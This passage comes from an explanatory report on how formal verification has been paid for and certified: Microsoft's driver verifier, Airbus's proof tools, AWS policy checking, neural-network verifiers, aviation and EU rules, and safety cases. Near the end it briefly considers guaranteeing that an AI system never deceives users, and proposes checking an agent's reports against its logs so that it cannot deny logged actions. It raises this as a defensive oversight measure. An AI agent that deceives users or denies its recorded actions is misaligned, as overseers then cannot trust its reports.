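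The project also made rules easier to write. A senior manager had complained early on that writing a rule took a PhD. After the team wrote guidelines, engineers and interns with no background in formal verification wrote or revised 150 of the 210 rules in the 2009 version. When a rule was awkward to express, the designers of a new driver interface tried to change the interface.

Microsoft created demand for Static Driver Verifier by requiring a driver maker to run it to obtain certification for Windows Server, as *Angelic Checking within Static Driver Verifier* reports. The tool was technically successful, but it lost its main source of demand when Microsoft decided to accept a different check instead, and Microsoft retired it. According to Microsoft's *SDV Deprecation Announcement*, certification for new versions needs only results from CodeQL, which lets developers search code for suspicious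 patterns as if it were a database. CodeQL works on more kinds of project, and developers can write their own queries. But a search that finds no suspicious patterns is weaker evidence than a check of every path through a model of the driver, and Microsoft acknowledged that CodeQL didn't yet offer all the same checks.

In aviation, the demand comes from safety certification. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that projects following the aviation software standard DO-178B can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development work, so aviation companies have a clear reason to buy tools that replace tests. At Airbus, engineers write a precondition and a postcondition for each C function, and a tool called Caveat tries to prove that the function meets this specification. This "unit proof" replaced some of the tests for critical software on the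 A380, A400M and A350, and reduced the total effort, largely because engineers can repeat the proofs during maintenance.

Another tool, Astrée, needs no handwritten specification for its main task, because the rules of the C language already define errors such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* reports that in November 2003 Astrée proved the A340's main flight-control program free of such errors. The analysis of the 132,000-line program took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC and produced no false alarms. False alarms can make such a tool impractical, because even one per hundred operations would leave a thousand to investigate in a program with 100,000 operations.

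Getting proofs accepted took longer than building the tools. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris, Wiels et al., 2009) still listed Astrée's proofs among the techniques Airbus was validating for future use, although the tool could by then handle 500,000 lines of code. Caveat was already in use, but only because Airbus had persuaded the authorities to accept it as an alternative to the tests in the standard. The next version, DO-178C, appeared in late 2011 with a supplement, DO-333, that explicitly allows proof to replace some tests.

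Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers the closest precedent for a mass-market check. Its customers write policies that determine who may read or change their data. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, gave the policy language a mathematical meaning and built a tool, Zelkova, that translates questions about policies into logic. A typical obligation might be:

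for every request r, if policy P allows r, then r comes from inside the company.

The obligation concerns a language that Amazon designed and a program that Amazon runs, so nobody has to model the physical world. Checking a policy is PSPACE-complete in general, which makes it at least as hard as every problem in NP, but most real policies are easy to check. Zelkova answers 99% of its queries within 160 milliseconds, so a customer can check a policy again after every edit. Proof also helps Amazon sell its services by making changes less risky. AWS says automated reasoning has let it update one system every one or two months instead of three or four times a year.

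| Condition | Intel | Microsoft | Airbus | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed statement | meaning of each instruction | shared driver rules | C language rules, or a contract per function | questions in a formal policy language |
| Automatic tool | no, experts guide it | yes | Astrée yes, Caveat partly | yes |
| Known cost | a steady team of five to eight | at most 20 minutes per check | hours per program with Astrée | usually under 0.2 seconds |
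| Third-party check | not needed | Microsoft reviews the results | authorities review the evidence | customers mostly rely on Amazon |
| Cheap rechecking | nightly and weekly | on every build | during maintenance | on every edit |
| Who pays, and why | Intel, to avoid recalls | driver makers, for certification (until Microsoft dropped the requirement) | Airbus, to replace tests | Amazon and its customers, for security |

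None of these businesses seems to have depended on a certificate that a sceptical buyer could check with a small independent program. People trusted the tool or the company running it, and aviation has a formal procedure, tool qualification, for justifying that trust. Intel, Microsoft and Amazon could also decide largely on their own what statement to prove, because each had designed the system it described, whereas a company that sells a pedestrian detector can't decide on its own what counts as a pedestrian.

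### What a buyer can get for machine learning in 2026

Most network verifiers are research tools, and α,β-CROWN and Marabou are free to download. A few established vendors sell related products. MathWorks offers a verification library for networks built in MATLAB, and the German company AbsInt has sold Astrée since December 2009. Astrée can help show that the C code implementing a network never divides by zero, but it cannot check whether the network's advice is good.

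A buyer will probably spend the most on the people who choose the property, the input ranges and the method. On Urban's twelve-unit braking network, for example, plain intervals put the difference between the two scores anywhere between about −6,171 and 5,000, so they can't show that "landing" has the higher score. Someone has to recognise this as a weakness of the method, not of the network, and switch to tighter bounds. Computing is usually cheaper. The 1,043 hours that Akinwande and colleagues needed for their simulated car would cost about $3,100 at the same assumed $3 an hour, but the result covers only one stationary obstacle in greyscale.

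Companies can buy a service that checks individual chatbot answers. The University of Washington's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* describes Automated Reasoning checks, a feature of Amazon's Bedrock platform that compares text with an organisation's policies. The feature uses cvc5, the solver that also checked Marabou's rejected cases. cvc5 handles about a billion calls a day across all its uses at Amazon.

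A small invented example shows roughly how this kind of check works. A staff handbook grants parental leave to full-time employees with at least a year's service, which becomes:

eligible if and only if full-time and months ≥ 12.

An employee says they have worked there for two years, and the chatbot replies that this is enough to qualify. The solver looks for a case in which the rules hold and the reply is wrong. It finds a part-time employee with 24 months of service, so the reply doesn't follow from the handbook. The chatbot should have asked about working hours first.

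The logical step can be sound, but the handbook and the reply have to be translated into logic first, and no proof covers that translation. If the formal rule omits "full-time", the solver approves the wrong answer. The check also covers only what the policy covers, so it is useful for leave, refunds and insurance terms, where the customer has already written the rules and is responsible for them. It won't establish that a reply is harmless or that the employee described the situation truthfully.

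Zero-knowledge proofs address the seller who won't reveal the weights. The seller publishes a fingerprint h, a short code that in practice no one can reproduce with different weights, and then proves:

there are weights w and a certificate c such that fingerprint(w) = h and check(w, property, c) = accept.

The buyer learns that the hidden network has the property without seeing w or c. If the seller also runs the network, the seller must further prove that each answer came from the weights with that fingerprint. Commercial work has concentrated on this second kind of proof, which establishes which model produced an output but does not guarantee that the output is safe.

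Computing time is the main limit. The overhead of zero-knowledge proofs varies widely, but suppose that producing one takes 10,000 times as long as running the check directly. A certificate that Marabou's C++ checker handles in 0.03 seconds would then take five minutes, which a customer could tolerate. That checker has not been proved correct. The Imandra checker has, but it needs 25 seconds, which would become almost three days. The seller would therefore have to choose between a fast checker and one that has been proved correct. Using zero-knowledge proofs also adds their software to the trusted base.

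### What certifiers accept

Aviation has the clearest rules for using proof in place of tests. With tests, engineers measure which parts of the code the tests have run. That measurement makes no sense for a proof about all inputs, so DO-333 replaces it with four requirements, which Moy and Ledinot describe. The applicant must show that:

- the proofs cover every requirement, and every assumption behind them is justified
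- the requirements specify an output for all input conditions
- the code contains no unintended dependence of outputs on inputs
- the code contains nothing that serves no requirement

These would be hard to meet for a neural network. The ten ACAS Xu properties don't specify the correct advisory for most encounters. One could instead require the network to agree with the lookup table it replaces, but then a proof would have to cover every encounter. It is also unclear what it would mean for one of the network's weights to serve a requirement. Railway and security standards raise a similar difficulty because they usually assume an implementation that people can read and compare with its specification.

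The verification tools are another obstacle. Moy and Ledinot note that DO-178C doesn't allow unsound tools, so an applicant for certification would have to explain wrong answers like those verifiers gave at VNN-COMP 2026.

Rules for learned components are still unfinished. The European aviation regulator, EASA, published a concept paper in 2024 that sets out a process called learning assurance for systems that assist people or work alongside them. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are writing a joint standard for developing machine-learning components, ED-324/ARP6983. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) reports that the standard was still a draft in October 2026. Until it is final, a supplier can't be sure how much testing a proof about a network will replace.

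Regulators will probably want failure rates as well. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that aviation guidance deliberately avoids failure probabilities for ordinary software and relies on a rigorous process instead. For learned components, Pai expects both. In Pai's example, a camera on a taxiing aircraft looks for "No Entry" signs and warns the pilots. Losing the warning counts as a minor failure, because the pilots should see the sign anyway, so it may happen once in 1,000 flight hours. The safety analysis allots missed signs a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, then halves this because a flight passes two signs on average. (Pai still gives the result per flight, but it makes more sense as a limit per sign.)

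The system examines 12 images of each sign. Suppose it raises the alert if the network finds the sign in at least six of them (an invented threshold). If the network misses the sign in 12% of images and the misses are independent, the system overlooks about 1.6 signs in 10,000, which is within the limit of 2 in 10,000. But consecutive images of one sign look much alike, so the misses may not be independent. If one sign in 1,000 is so dirty that the network misses it in every image, the failure rate is at least five times the limit.

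By the 3/n rule, testing 15,000 varied signs without a miss would demonstrate the target, and a test of that size is feasible. For a failure that could destroy an aircraft, the usual limit is one failure per billion flight hours, and the same rule would require three billion hours without a failure. Proof would be most valuable for such failures, but only if someone can state the property to be proved. A proof that the network gives the same answer for slightly altered images doesn't provide a rate of missed signs.

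Road-vehicle standards combine proof, tests and argument in a similar way. ISO 26262, which covers faults in a car's electronics and software, recommends formal verification for software at its two highest integrity levels but doesn't require it. ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 matter more for perception. The first covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a working camera blinded by low sun, and the second covers AI in vehicles. Both lead manufacturers to argue from the conditions of use, the data and the test results, because the requirements can rarely be written as formulas.

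The EU AI Act doesn't require proof either. Once its duties for high-risk systems apply, providers of those systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must run evaluations that include adversarial testing. A provider could offer a proof as part of its evidence, but a competitor with good test results may satisfy the same article more cheaply. Under the Act, a provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Providers would therefore have a reason to pay for a proof if such a standard specified a formula and allowed them to meet it by proving that formula.

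### Safety cases and four kinds of evidence

When no standard settles the matter, engineers often write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) breaks such an argument into claims, evidence and the reasoning that connects them. Formal methods are one of its seven families of evidence. For the car in the cross-wind, a proof would support the claim that the controller keeps it on the road, but measurements would have to support the proof's assumption about the sensor's error.

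Lee and colleagues find that arguments of this kind weaken for modern AI. Developers discover a model's abilities after training it, and evaluators often have no agreed correct answers to compare its outputs with. The owner of an application may also depend on another company's language model, which can change without notice and may leave the safety case outdated. A safety case for an aircraft part can stay fixed until the next design change.

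The University of York's AMLAS method is a six-stage procedure for building a safety case for a learned component, from the safety requirements through data and training to verification and deployment. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it for systems that learn by trial and error. The paper's simulated delivery vehicle must have a probability of at least 0.6 of reaching its destination before its energy runs out. It must also spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and "not collide with the obstacle on any mission with probability of 0.1".

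The collision requirement presumably means that the probability of a collision may be at most 0.1. Read literally, it could also mean that the vehicle must avoid collisions with a probability of 0.1. A human reviewer will usually guess the intended meaning, but a verifier needs a requirement with only one meaning. Safety cases can include requirements that nobody has formalised, which is why regulators and developers can use them for language models. However, two reviewers can disagree about whether the argument succeeds, and no program can settle the disagreement.

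Tan's framework, published in October 2026, helps by labelling what each part of such an argument rests on. It concerns the use of AI in engineering work, such as AI-written design files, but the labels suit networks too. Every condition that a guarantee depends on gets one of four kinds of evidence:

- Proof: someone has proved a mathematical obligation.
- Empirical: data support the condition, with some statistical uncertainty.
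- Organisational: a person or body with the authority to decide has recorded a decision.
- Engineering: reviews, tests or past use support an assumption that nobody has proved.

Only proof discharges an obligation. Tan describes the other conditions as "satisfied with stated evidence". For the payment rule in the section on language models, a proof can establish that the gate blocks every payment over $1,000 that lacks a logged approval. The claim that every payment passes through the gate would probably rest on engineering evidence, and the list of people who may approve payments would probably rest on an organisational decision. How often those people approve requests they should refuse is an empirical question.

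Tan tried the framework on an analysis of a wing spar, the main beam of a wing, split into 17 tasks. An AI-written program for the spar's shape passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt, so the analysis could use it. The calculated stresses looked acceptable, but the evidence that the calculation was fine-grained enough didn't meet the standard set in advance, so under Tan's rules those results went to an engineer instead of being passed. The study is small and its author ran it, and Tan doesn't claim that it shows the spar is safe.

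The labels also show that little of today's network verification would count as proof. Tan treats a checker's soundness as proved only if a proof of it exists, and otherwise as an engineering assumption. A verdict from α,β-CROWN without a certificate therefore rests partly on engineering evidence, however good the tool's record. Marabou with the Imandra checker comes closer to full proof, although the proof doesn't cover the code that prepares the query. A weakness of the framework is that work counts as ready once all its evidence is of an "adequate kind", and people have to decide what is adequate, so buyers should ask for the labels as well as whether the work is "ready".

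### Three obligations scored

The table scores three obligations against the six conditions, with 1 for met, ½ for partly met and 0 for not met. The scores are judgements. The collision-avoidance rule is an ACAS Xu property, and image robustness is local robustness on a fixed set of test images.

| Condition | Collision-avoidance rule | Image robustness | "Never deceives the user" |
|---|---|---|---|
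| Agreed statement | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Automatic tool | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Known cost | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Third-party check | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Cheap rechecking | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Someone pays | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4½ | 3 | 1 |

The collision-avoidance rule does best because its inputs are a few physical quantities and several tools can prove or refute it. Researchers have published the formula, but no finished aviation standard requires it or specifies how many tests the proof would replace, so the rule earns only half a point there. Aircraft makers already pay heavily for verification, so a standard could raise that to a full point fairly quickly. A third party can rerun the queries with another tool, though most tools don't produce a proof certificate.

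Image robustness has a largely standard formula but no agreed ε. A seller can still quote a maximum price. Checking 10,000 images for up to 1,000 seconds each, as Kaulen did, takes at most 2,800 hours, or about $8,300 at $3 an hour. The seller can't promise how many images the tool will reach a verdict on, and the buyer must pay again after every retraining. The zero for demand is the harder problem. The buyer of a pedestrian detector worries less about changes of two brightness steps in 255 than about dirt, fog and unusual clothing, which tests cover better than the available proofs do.

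By contrast, many companies would pay for a guarantee that a system "never deceives the user", and a false statement to a customer can have legal consequences. But there is no agreed formula for this obligation, so there is nothing to check with a tool, put a price on or recheck. A single zero can be enough to prevent a sale, so the totals understate the difference between the three obligations.

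A seller could offer the narrower rule that an agent never denies an action recorded in its log. The rule fits on one line, a simple program can check it after every report, and an auditor with the log can repeat the check. It would probably score at least as well as the collision-avoidance rule, if the seller describes it as a check of reports against logs and not as a proof of honesty.
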